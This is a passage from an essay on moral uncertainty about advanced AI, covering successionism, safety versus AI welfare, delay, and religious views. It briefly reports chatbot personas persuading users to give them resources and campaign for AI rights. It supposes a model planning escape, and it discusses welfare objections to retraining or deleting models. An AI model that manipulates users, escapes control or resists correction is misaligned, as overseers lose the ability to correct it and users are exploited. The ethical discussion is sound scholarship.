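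Nobody knows what people would believe after ideal reflection, and there may be no single answer. In one of Conitzer's memoirs, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council has many competing theories and decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light. A planner who asks an AI to predict the result of human reflection has already let the AI decide who gets a say. AIs could also manipulate people. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older chatbot, persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and warns against mistaking better persuasion for better moral philosophy.

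The reflection rule could exclude either successionism or the attachment to humanity that leads most people to oppose successionism. Someone who applies the rule today is likely to find that it leaves only the views they already hold.

A planner could instead give a say to people who accept that others may veto their plans. This would exclude successionists who would replace humanity by force and include those who would wait for consent. Under Gloor's compromise, people with downside-focused views would make a similar promise, never to try to make extinction more likely. But a strict total utilitarian would ignore a veto whenever enough was at stake, and a believer in absolute rights might refuse to let anyone veto the rescue of an innocent person. The rule is also harder to apply when a planner is torn between two moral theories, because only people can promise to accept a veto.

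A successionist who accepts other people's vetoes and promises never to act without consent could still veto alignment research. Planners could prevent this by letting holders of a disputed view veto only irreversible actions. Successionists could then veto permanent human control, and everyone else could veto replacement, but neither side could stop research that keeps both options open. The earlier calculation suggests that many successionists should accept this rule, because they gain from any chance that humans later create a worthy successor. But it is hard to decide what counts as irreversible, since a 50-year delay leaves humanity's options open yet is final for people who die during it.

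### Where AI safety and AI welfare conflict

People can worry about AI welfare without wanting AI to replace anyone. They disagree with AI safety researchers mainly over methods. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) point out that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on humans or other animals. They mention constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration, suffering, death and disenfranchisement, and conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare.

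The table gives some examples, with changes that might reduce the harm if the systems have interests.

| Safety measure | Human equivalent | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Confining a model to a test environment | Captivity | Relax the limits as evidence of good behaviour grows |
| Inventing scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave | Deception | Be honest with the model outside tests |
| Inspecting a model's internal states | Surveillance | Look only for signs of danger or distress |
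| Retraining a model that has the wrong goals | Forced alteration | Keep a copy of the earlier version |
| Deleting a model | Death | Store the model so that someone can run it again |

The comparisons may mislead. Shutting down a stored model could be more like sedating it than killing it. Early training might not override a system's wishes, because the system may have none until training produces them. Retraining a finished model against its stated preferences is harder to defend on these grounds.

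Long, Sebo and Sims call for measures that serve both aims where possible. Research on a model's internal states is a promising example, since it might reveal both hidden plans and signs of distress. Successful alignment could help too, because a system that wants to do what people ask has less reason to resist, and people have less reason to confine it. There is something troubling about designing a being to be content with whatever its makers do to it, but a contented system would at least suffer less than an equally restricted one that badly wanted to escape. Slower development could also prevent people from creating vast numbers of suffering systems before anyone knows how to recognise their suffering.

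Some conflicts will remain. If developers suspect that a model is planning to escape, they may have to shut it down without warning, even if it might be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right. Many safety measures would fail a robustness screen that included the view that every such shutdown is murder, but they could pass if the screen instead included a view that weighs the model's interests against the danger to everyone else.

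### A vote or a constraint

A planner could represent possible moral patients by giving them a vote or by limiting what anyone may do to them. A vote fits the screen poorly because some moral patients, such as babies and chickens, have interests but no moral views. An impartial moral view already counts AI wellbeing if the planner thinks AI systems might have any, so giving AI systems a separate delegate could count the same interests twice.

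Enough copies of an AI system could also outvote humans, even if each copy's vote is weighted by its chance of being conscious. Suppose there are a trillion copies of a system with a 1% chance of being conscious. If each copy gets a hundredth of a vote, they have ten billion votes between them, which is more than the number of humans alive. Because the copies are alike, there may still be a 99% chance that none of them has any interests. Whoever trained the system would also have decided how the copies vote.

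A constraint avoids these problems. Laws against cruelty to animals limit what people may do to animals without giving animals a vote. A similar rule for AI might require developers to use a gentler method whenever the expected harm it prevents is greater than its expected downsides. If a training method has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 10 units, so developers should switch to a harmless method with downsides of 5 units, but not if switching would increase the expected harm to humans by 50 units.

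The numbers would be rough, and the rule needs a common scale for harm and cost. An absolute ban on harming possible moral patients would need no such scale, but it might rule out shutting down a dangerous model. A middle course is to ban the worst treatment unless there is a safety reason for it, and to weigh harm against cost in all other cases.

The choice between a vote and a constraint also affects who ends up in charge. Bentham's Bulldog suggests political rights for digital minds as one of the more promising routes to a handover, because the minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. A constraint protects AI systems without giving them that control. Waiting to give AI systems a say wrongs any that already deserve one. But people could still extend the vote later, and they probably couldn't take it back once a trillion AI systems had it.

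## Delaying AI and status quo bias

Slower AI development would leave more time for decisions like these. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (full text reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

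In November, Dario Amodei went further and recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. By contrast, over 50,000 people have signed a statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

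### Does the case for delay favour humans?

The usual moral case for delay is that it gives researchers time to make AI safer, and that even a small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs what is lost by reaching an enormous future slightly later.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that this case depends on a preference for the human species, although it looks utilitarian. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed everyone could build a civilisation of their own. If their lives went as well as ours would have, the enormous future would still happen. Barnett compares this to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next. He agrees that an AI takeover that killed everyone would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but thinks their interests usually favour developing AI quickly, because advanced AI could cure the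 diseases that will otherwise kill them.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could support delay on other grounds, for example if AI systems would not be conscious or would create immense suffering. He complains that people who favour delay rarely defend such claims.

One commenter replied that it is a strong claim to say an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that Barnett couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling his opponents speciesist. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric and that he would suspend judgment, because an AI civilisation could be much worse than ours or much better.

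Suspending judgment doesn't remove the case for delay unless the possibilities balance almost exactly. Let R be the expected value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human one. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (1 − R) of the human future. Suppose a year's delay loses a billionth of that future. If R is 0.99, the cut is worth 0.0001 of the future, which is 100,000 times the loss from delay. If R is 1.01, the cut does an equal amount of harm. So a total utilitarian's verdict on delay depends on whether R is above or below 1, and Barnett is right that advocates of delay need to give some argument about this.

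Another commenter said that we share genes and culture with the next generation of humans, so they are much more likely than AI systems to care about what we care about. Barnett pointed out that developers train AI systems on human writing, so the systems won't have arbitrary values. The commenter added that people alive today have obligations to past and future generations and no right to trade away their descendants' influence. The commenter's points give people a reason to want humanity to continue beyond attachment to a genetic category, but they don't make the utilitarian argument work.

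They also disagreed about whether AI systems would matter morally. Barnett noted that many arguments for AI risk assume that AI systems will have preferences, so anyone who denies this has less reason to fear a takeover. His critic answered that acting on goals may not be enough to make a being matter morally. That answer seems correct, since a system could be dangerous even if nothing is good or bad for it.

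Finally, Barnett doubted that common-sense morality gives much weight to the human species. He imagined a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years in a utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens take over the world. In the second, everyone alive gets two hellish years and dies painfully, and then new humans replace them. Most people would surely choose the first, but that shows only that they care more about avoiding misery than about preserving humanity. A fairer test would give the present generation the same 100 good years in both futures and vary only who comes next.

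### Who chooses the baseline?

Whether a delay counts as good also depends on what it is compared with. The baseline is usually what would happen anyway, but people can disagree about what would happen or choose a different baseline. This table gives illustrative values for three policies, in each view's own units.

| Policy | Person-affecting view | Total utilitarian view |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 50 | 50 |
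| One-year delay | 52 | 60 |
| 50-year delay | 30 | 70 |

If the baseline is no slowdown, the one-year delay passes a robustness screen and the 50-year delay fails. If a 50-year ban is already in force, neither ending it nor shortening it to one year passes, because both are worse than the ban on the total utilitarian view. The ban therefore stays, even though it would have failed the screen as a new proposal. Whoever chooses the baseline can decide the outcome without changing anyone's moral views or any of the facts.

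The baseline can also change with companies' plans. Anthropic has already put off its next training run by six weeks, so a law requiring that delay would have zero value there compared with what would happen anyway, which isn't enough to pass the screen. The same law would look much better if a company threatened to race ahead. Like Ben in the earlier trade, that company could gain from misleading others about its plans.

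The wording of a proposal can suggest a baseline. The July statement speaks of realising AI's potential. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI objected that this makes AI sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care, when it is more like an explosive. He added that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Soares's baseline is that AI development is halted, and the companies have to justify resuming it.

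### How much safety must a year buy?

For people now alive, the cost of delay can be compared directly with the benefit. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, which is a strong assumption. A one-year delay then costs 60 million lives, or 0.73% of the population. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. So the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by

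60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points.

Even if AI takes ten years to produce the cures, a one-year delay would still postpone them from year ten to year eleven, adding about one year of deaths.

The required cut is smaller if AI would do less for people's health.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.73 points |
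| AI would prevent half of them | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of them | 0.07 points |
| AI would prevent all of them, but each person saved would gain only 10 years, while extinction would cost the average person 40 | 0.18 points |

The required cut is also smaller if AI is very dangerous, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the initial risk is 50%, the figure in the first row halves.

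Short waits would have to cut the risk by much less. On the first row's assumption, Anthropic's 14-day wait would have to cut it by about 0.03 points, and a 60-to-90-day wait by 0.12 to 0.18 points. But the waits add up if every new generation of models has one. Four 60-day waits would total 240 days and would have to cut the risk by almost half a point.

Barnett made a similar calculation using a 2% risk of catastrophe and a ten-year pause that would halve it. At 68 million deaths a year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, about 8.3% of the population, to reduce the risk by one percentage point. His critic agreed that a pause with those effects would be bad for people now alive, but had offered the 2% only as a lower bound and expected a pause to cut the risk by more than a point a year. Amodei also thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, although he argues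 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the day was like studying human psychology in bacteria. If two years would halve a 10% risk, each year would cut it by 2.5 points, more than three times the break-even figure. Most of this disagreement is about facts, and a person-affecting view could support either side.

### Bostrom's timing model

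The paper by Bostrom that gave the 97% cut-off for launching superintelligence now rather than never also has a model of how long to wait. Launching now would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety work reduces this risk by a fixed fraction each year. Let r be the continuous rate of that decline, m₀ the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The wait that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

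t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which match the lifespans behind the 97% figure. The formula then gives these waits:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
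| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime if the work makes little progress, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is more than three times the actual rate because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough to survive the next few years. With an initial risk of 5%, waiting is worthwhile in the model only if the risk starts to fall by at least 2.3 percentage points a year. At the actual death rate, about 0.6 points would be enough. The higher rate is more realistic for delays of several decades, because people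 now alive will have grown old, but the proposals of 2026 mostly concern delays of weeks or months.

Bostrom's richer models show why he favours a pause just before full deployment. He expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after the system is finished, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with that work. It can therefore be worth speeding up earlier development to reach that point, then pausing for a few months or years. Tests improve the plan further, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

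The best launch date also differs from person to person, even among people who share a person-affecting view. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom concludes that giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch.

When he posted the paper online, Bostrom stressed that it leaves out important factors, including the impersonal value of reducing existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But an impersonal standard doesn't justify waiting forever. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) includes the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. If those risks total 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily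 a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Applying the reversal test

People may also oppose a change simply because it is a change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It cites a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. In the group with more reliable service, about 60% chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% chose to keep what they had, and under 6% wanted the more reliable service.

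Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity needs to explain why the present level happens to be better than the levels on either side. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. Most people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it, but few can say why today's level should be the best.

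The test mainly challenges people who defend the current schedule for superintelligence. Competition, investment and chip supply determine when it arrives, and they are unlikely to produce the best balance between safety and speed. Someone who opposes both a one-year delay and a one-year acceleration therefore needs to explain why the current date is better than either. This doesn't apply to people who want a delay and oppose acceleration, because they consistently think later is better.

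The test gives a different result when applied to how capable AI systems are. A person who wants to stop at today's level probably wouldn't want to return to the systems of 2020, so they need to explain why today's level is the right one. They might answer that people can still control today's systems but may be unable to control superintelligent ones. If true, that is a good answer. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and superintelligence would be one.

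It is unclear what the status quo is. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A limit on using AI to build AI preserves the status quo if that means the speed of progress before this help, but is a radical change if it means continued acceleration.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test addresses the objection that change itself does harm. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brains, so people take a safe gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will end up more intelligent than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, so the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

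In a similar case for AI, a discovery is expected to bring superintelligence a year sooner, and governments impose waiting periods that restore the original date. If the discovery then proves useless and the waiting periods stay, superintelligence will arrive a year later than people first expected. Anyone who would keep the waiting periods should probably have supported them without the discovery. But repealing them isn't absurd in the way that poisoning the water is, because 60 million people might die as a result of keeping them. We therefore still need the break-even calculation to decide whether to keep them.

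### Reasons for caution

Favouring the status quo isn't always a bias. Bostrom and Ord mention the money and effort that change takes, which may explain why the United States hasn't adopted the metric system even though few people doubt that it is better. Advanced AI could force societies to rewrite laws and help millions of people find new work. This supports a delay only if preparation makes the change easier, since an unprepared society would face the same disruption a year later.

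Uncertainty about AI's effects doesn't by itself justify delaying it, because the effects could turn out better than expected as well as worse. Bostrom and Ord imagine early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The hominids could have listed many dangers but would never have foreseen music or literature.

Irreversibility is a stronger reason to delay. People can still launch superintelligence after waiting, but they probably can't undo a launch. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 39% risk of killing everyone, so launching it now carries a 20% risk on average. A year of testing would show which risk is real, and five more years of work would reduce the higher risk to 1%. If developers launch after one year when the risk is 1% and after six when it is 39%, about 3.5% of people now alive would die on average, either during the wait or in a catastrophe,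 compared with 20% if they launched immediately. This advantage disappears if developers would launch after the first year whatever the tests showed.

The July statement is easier to defend than an actual delay because building the tools for a slowdown doesn't postpone any cures, so the break-even calculation doesn't apply until someone uses the tools. Building them might still fail a robustness screen if the views tested include the expectation that governments will misuse them, or the belief that AI should replace humanity as soon as possible.

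Consent is another reason. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but patients can normally refuse surgery, and nobody could opt out of a launch. On many duty-based views, a company wrongs eight billion people if it exposes them to a serious risk without asking, even if the gamble improves their life expectancy. The demand for strong public support addresses this objection. People who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either, although endangering someone is different from not yet having a cure for them. The old and the young may want different launch dates, so public support would have to mean less than unanimity.

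### Inaction as the default

A screen that has "do nothing" as its default never tests whether inaction is acceptable, even though doing nothing about AI can be terrible on some moral views. Doing nothing could mean letting companies race, which a total utilitarian may oppose because of the extra risk of extinction. It could also mean leaving a ban in place, and someone with a person-affecting view may count up to 60 million avoidable deaths a year against that.

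Some duty-based views treat harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, which could justify giving inaction a special status. Utilitarians reject that distinction. A screen that always permits inaction therefore favors some of the moral views it is supposed to treat equally.

The screen's result also depends on who applies it, because "doing nothing" means different things for different actors. For a government, it means letting companies build superintelligence, while for a company it means not building it. With the values in the earlier table, the screen would rule out a 50-year government ban, because the ban is worse on the person-affecting view. But a company that applied the same screen and could decide the matter alone would have to hold off for those 50 years, because going ahead is worse on the total utilitarian view.

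A planner can avoid this by comparing every policy with every other and rejecting only those that are worse than some alternative on all the views. In the table, this rules out no slowdown, since a one-year delay is better on both views. The planner would then need another rule, such as expected choiceworthiness or bargaining, to choose between the one-year and 50-year delays.

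## Religious and non-Western judgments of AI safety measures

The rules discussed so far assume that people who hold a moral view can rank policies by how good the results would be. Many religious and philosophical traditions start from different questions, which may include whether an act is permitted, who has the authority to perform it, or how it changes the person who does it. The Catholic Church is a good first case because it has set out its position on AI in some detail.

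### What the Vatican teaches about AI

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican offices published in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, grounds its judgments in human dignity. It holds that people have worth because God created them in his image, so an unborn child or an unconscious adult has as much worth as anyone else. On this view, because human worth doesn't depend on capability, a machine can't acquire it by becoming more capable.

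The note also holds that only humans are moral agents, who choose freely and accept the consequences, so people must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. It says people should judge a use of AI by its ends, its means, and the view of human life built into the technology. In its view, AI is "a tool, not a person". AI can imitate empathy but has none, because emotions involve a whole person relating to the world, and the body is central to that.

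The note discusses extinction in its treatment of war. The Vatican argues that machines that kill precisely are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that the danger some researchers call existential deserves serious attention. But it considers misuse by malicious people more immediate and pressing. It wants a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and a clear stand against any application that inherently threatens human life and dignity.

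Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a papal letter with more authority than a note from Vatican offices. When he presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed". Mares (2026, *Disarm AI ‘for Humanity’s Sake,’ Pope Says*) reports that he came to this view through conversations with industry leaders, some of whom warned him about autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. Leo had talked about an AI pause long before the public argument over one in September, according to Wysocki (2026, *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*). Later that month he told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about a catastrophe but that people couldn't just sit back (Dulle 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*).

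This teaching supports much alignment research. The Vatican warns that people may lose control of systems that learn more and more independently, and it wants algorithms to be secure, robust and transparent. But it would reject the handover that Bentham's Bulldog proposed, no matter how wise the AI was. In its note, the Vatican warns that people who turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which to share their responsibilities, risk idolatry by making it a substitute for God.

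A ban on superintelligence is harder to judge by Catholic teaching. The Church welcomes technology as a way for people to take part in God's work, but opposes technology that inherently threatens life. Catholics who accept both points can still disagree about whether superintelligence inherently threatens life or is dangerous only when used carelessly.

The note rules out treating AI systems as persons but leaves room for weaker protections. The Catechism, the Church's summary of its teaching, does not treat animals as persons, yet it condemns making them suffer needlessly. A Catholic who came to believe that some AI systems could suffer might extend the same rule to them.

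### A Thomist case against extinction

The Vatican's note has a few paragraphs on extinction. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) starts from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who shaped much of Catholic thought, and argues that Christians should treat extinction as extremely important.

For a utilitarian, preventing human extinction matters mostly because the future could contain so many lives. If humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives. Making that future more likely by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a billion lives. Riedener gives three other reasons that don't depend on counting lives, all of which concern humans destroying themselves before any other intelligence has succeeded them.

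In his account of natural law, Aquinas thought that God's plan for people shows in the inclinations God gave them, which include having and raising children. An individual may stay celibate, because the duty to continue the species falls on humanity as a whole. If humanity destroyed itself, it would permanently fail in that duty and lose the chance to achieve anything else it exists to do.

Another relevant sin is pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest. A proud person claims powers that belong to God, including the power to decide who lives. If people died out because they could not control their own inventions, they would have overestimated their power and accidentally decided that no one would live after them.

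Riedener's last reason is the special value of humanity. Aquinas held that humans are the only bodily creatures able to know God. On this view, a universe without humans would lack a whole kind of goodness. A standard utilitarian, by contrast, sees only a difference of degree between the value of flourishing societies and that of one lizard enjoying the sun.

Many Christians would object to Aquinas's own versions of these ideas, which led him to condemn suicide and all sex that couldn't lead to children. Riedener thinks looser versions are enough. Christians who disagree about contraception can still find it hard to reconcile natural law with humanity causing its own extinction.

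Riedener also responds to believers who might expect God to prevent extinction, arguing that trust in God doesn't excuse drivers from checking their brakes and that the Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before the earth disappears. On Aquinas's view, AI developers aren't excused just because they don't intend to kill anyone. He allowed people to cause unintended harm only if it was proportionate to the good they sought and necessary for achieving it, and he held people responsible for deaths they caused through lack of due care.

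Riedener's most consequential reply is to the objection that a Christian might put famine relief ahead of work on AI risk, because Christian charity may favour people close at hand over distant generations. Riedener argues that avoiding extinction is a perfect negative duty rather than a form of charity. This means it is a strict duty not to do something, and nobody can make up for breaking it by being generous elsewhere. Strict duties also forbid Christians to kill, lie or steal to make extinction less likely, even though a utilitarian might have to.

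This reply works better for AI developers than for donors. A company that launches a dangerous system may break a duty not to endanger others, but a donor who has never built such a system seems to be helping others by paying for safety research, which is charity. Riedener avoids this problem by asking what humanity as a whole should do. Humanity might endanger itself by failing to restrain a reckless company, but it doesn't follow that each Christian has a strict duty to give.

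The test of proportion also makes a ban harder to defend than research. Riedener points out that safety research and international agreements would mean giving up little of the good that technology promises. A ban on superintelligence might mean giving up a lot, perhaps including the cures in the earlier break-even calculation, so a Thomist would need to estimate the same risks and benefits as everyone else.

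Riedener leaves open what to think if AI replaces humanity. The species would fail to preserve itself, but the universe might contain a more perfect form of reason. Aquinas's belief in angels, which have intellects but no bodies, complicates this question for the Vatican, because it means that lacking a body doesn't by itself show that AI has no intellect. A Thomist who wants to deny that AI has an intellect needs a further argument, for example that engineers cannot create the kind of soul that understanding requires.

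### Buddhist, Islamic, Confucian and Ubuntu views

Buddhists might seem easier to fit into the earlier categories, since the Buddha taught a way to end suffering. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argues in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) that AI developers should aim for ethical as well as technical excellence. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor and colleagues use the bodhisattva's vow to care for all sentient beings as a guide to designing intelligent systems. Both proposals support alignment research, but a system that simply gives users what they want would fall short, because Buddhists regard craving as a cause of suffering.

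A planner who models Buddhism as a view focused on preventing suffering could badly misjudge how Buddhists would see extinction. The first Buddhist precept forbids killing. Traditional teaching also holds that killing everyone wouldn't end their suffering, because they would be reborn, and that it would cut short human lives that offer a rare chance of liberation. Buddhists who don't believe in rebirth could still object on the basis of the precept. They could support a ban on superintelligence to prevent harm, or oppose one if they expected AI to relieve more suffering than it caused. In Buddhism, an AI system's moral standing would depend on whether it is sentient. In a conversation with scientists published in *Gentle Bridges*, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could one day enter a computer.

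Muslim scholars disagree about how much an action's results matter. Ezieddin Elmahjub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) builds on *maslaha*, roughly the public good, and identifies two readings of it in Islamic law. One is close to welfare and supports building AI where that does the most good. The other rests on duty and rejects utility as the only measure. Alignment research fits both, since jurists traditionally say the law exists to protect life and intellect, among other things. Under the first reading, the case for banning superintelligence would depend on the likely benefits, while under the second a jurist might ask whether anyone may take such a risk with other people's lives. If God gives each human being a soul, as Muslims usually believe, no engineer could make a person. But Islamic law also recognises duties to animals, which could be a model for duties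 to AI systems that can suffer.

Confucian ethics centres on relationships, roles and the slow cultivation of character. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, JeeLoo Liu proposes that robots should fulfil their assigned roles and help people become better. Pak-Hang Wong's *Rituals and Machines* (2019) addresses the worry that people lose moral skills when machines take over the practices that build those skills. Together, these ideas suggest that alignment research could do harm if it succeeded and people came to trust AI so much that they stopped making moral choices.

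Mencius, an early Confucian, called having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents. A Confucian could condemn extinction as a failure towards ancestors, much as Kaczmarek and Beard do, and support a ban for that reason. Other Confucians might leave the decision to a government they trusted to act for the common good. As for moral standing, Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler propose in *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?* (2023) that people give robots roles and obligations instead of rights, because rights encourage adversarial relationships.

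In Ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa, a person becomes a person through other people. Thaddeus Metz argues in *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021) that a machine built to produce the most good overall would neglect human dignity, the rights of groups and the special claims of family. By that standard, a system that perfectly followed total utilitarianism would be misaligned. Many African political thinkers also value making decisions by consensus, which counts against a few companies deciding whether to build superintelligence, and equally against a few governments banning it.

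Philosophers who draw on Ubuntu disagree about whether machines can have moral standing. Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Odei Ajei argue in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022) that a robot could have it through its relationships and social virtues. Thaddeus Metz ties moral status to a capacity for communal relationships, which include caring about the other party's good. A machine that nothing can benefit or harm would seem not to qualify, however friendly it appeared.

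The table gives a plausible judgment from each tradition, though many followers would disagree.

| Tradition | Alignment research | Ban on superintelligence | Moral standing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Good if people stay responsible | Depends on whether the danger is inherent | No personhood; perhaps protection from cruelty |
| Buddhist | Good if it serves compassion, not just users' wishes | Good if it prevents more suffering than it causes | Yes for sentient systems |
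| Islamic | Good if it protects life and intellect | Depends on the reading of the public good | No personhood; perhaps duties like those to animals |
| Confucian | Good unless people stop making moral choices | Good if it protects the line of generations | Roles instead of rights |
| Ubuntu | Good if the aim isn't total utility | Good if people reach it by consensus | Disputed |

Nearly every entry is conditional, so a planner who wants to score it as a plus or a minus has to decide whether its condition holds. For alignment research, the conditions conflict. For example, work that makes AI reliable enough to run a government would please Bentham's Bulldog but worry Catholics and Confucians.

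### What a score leaves out

Suppose a planner tries to enter Riedener's position in the robustness screen as a number for the value of the future. Project X lowers the risk of extinction from an asteroid by 0.2 percentage points, and project Y lowers the risk from AI by 0.1. Either disaster would leave the same empty planet, so X is twice as good by this measure. But Riedener suggests that allowing a natural extinction might not be as grave as causing one, because humans would not have destroyed themselves. A Thomist could reasonably prefer Y for this reason, which a score based only on the value of the future cannot reflect.

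Strict duties also cause problems. If the planner scores a breach of Riedener's duty at −1,000 and each poor person helped at +1, then helping 1,001 people makes up for the breach, which Riedener denies. If the breach scores minus infinity, any chance of it outweighs everything else, and no technology would pass. A threshold avoids both results, but whether an act crosses it depends on how people divide up their actions. Suppose the duty forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction. A company could launch ten systems, each with an independent risk of 0.5%, and expose everyone to a total risk of about 4.9% without breaking the rule.

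Riedener accepts some weighing here. Aquinas thought bad consequences don't make an act worse if they follow from it only accidentally and rarely. Riedener disagrees, since throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they would kill a passer-by only 5% of the time. Riedener suggests that people today would use expected value to judge such risks. So even in a morality of strict duties, judging which acts are careless requires estimating probabilities.

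An Islamic tradition about the Last Hour is harder to put in these terms. Most Muslims hold that God alone knows when the world will end. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet, anyone holding a sapling when the Hour arrives should plant it if they can. The tree will never grow, so planting it adds no value to the future and fails the strict screen, which rejects acts worth zero. The saying makes sense only if a good act can matter apart from its results. It also shows that people can leave the end of the world to God without concluding that they have nothing to do in the meantime.

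The zero also matters in ordinary cases, because many acts are permitted but not required, such as giving to one safety group instead of another. The screen rejects such an act if "permitted" counts as zero, and treats permission as approval if it counts as positive.

Philosophers sometimes answer that planners can build such judgments into the scores they give outcomes. They could score a world in which humans destroyed themselves through pride as worse than one in which an asteroid killed them. This can reproduce many of the verdicts, but a planner must already know the verdict to choose the score. Planners therefore can't use the score to explain the verdict or to work out whether it should change when the facts do. If a table records a Catholic's objection to a project as −5, readers can't tell that the objection would disappear once a human signed off on each decision.

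A better screen would record whether each view requires, permits or forbids an act, by whom, and under what conditions. It could then pass any project that at least one view supports and none forbids. This would preserve more of what the traditions claim, but the planner would have to describe projects in more detail. "Alignment research", for example, might pass only if researchers are honest with the public. The same deception could also get different verdicts. Tricking a model in a safety test wrongs nobody if the model is only a tool, as the Vatican believes, but it might wrong a system that a follower of Ubuntu regards as a member of the community.

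Credences raise a separate problem. Someone unsure about religion can give Catholic ethics a credence of 10%, but a devout Catholic doesn't normally hold the faith as one hypothesis among several, and would be unlikely to accept bargaining over God's commands in a moral parliament. The screen doesn't require credences, but it does require believers to accept that another tradition may block what they regard as a duty, and they have no obvious reason to agree. A believer who cooperates with such a rule probably does so to keep the peace with other people, which makes the arrangement closer to a moral trade than to a way of handling doubt.

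### Agreement on a conditional ban

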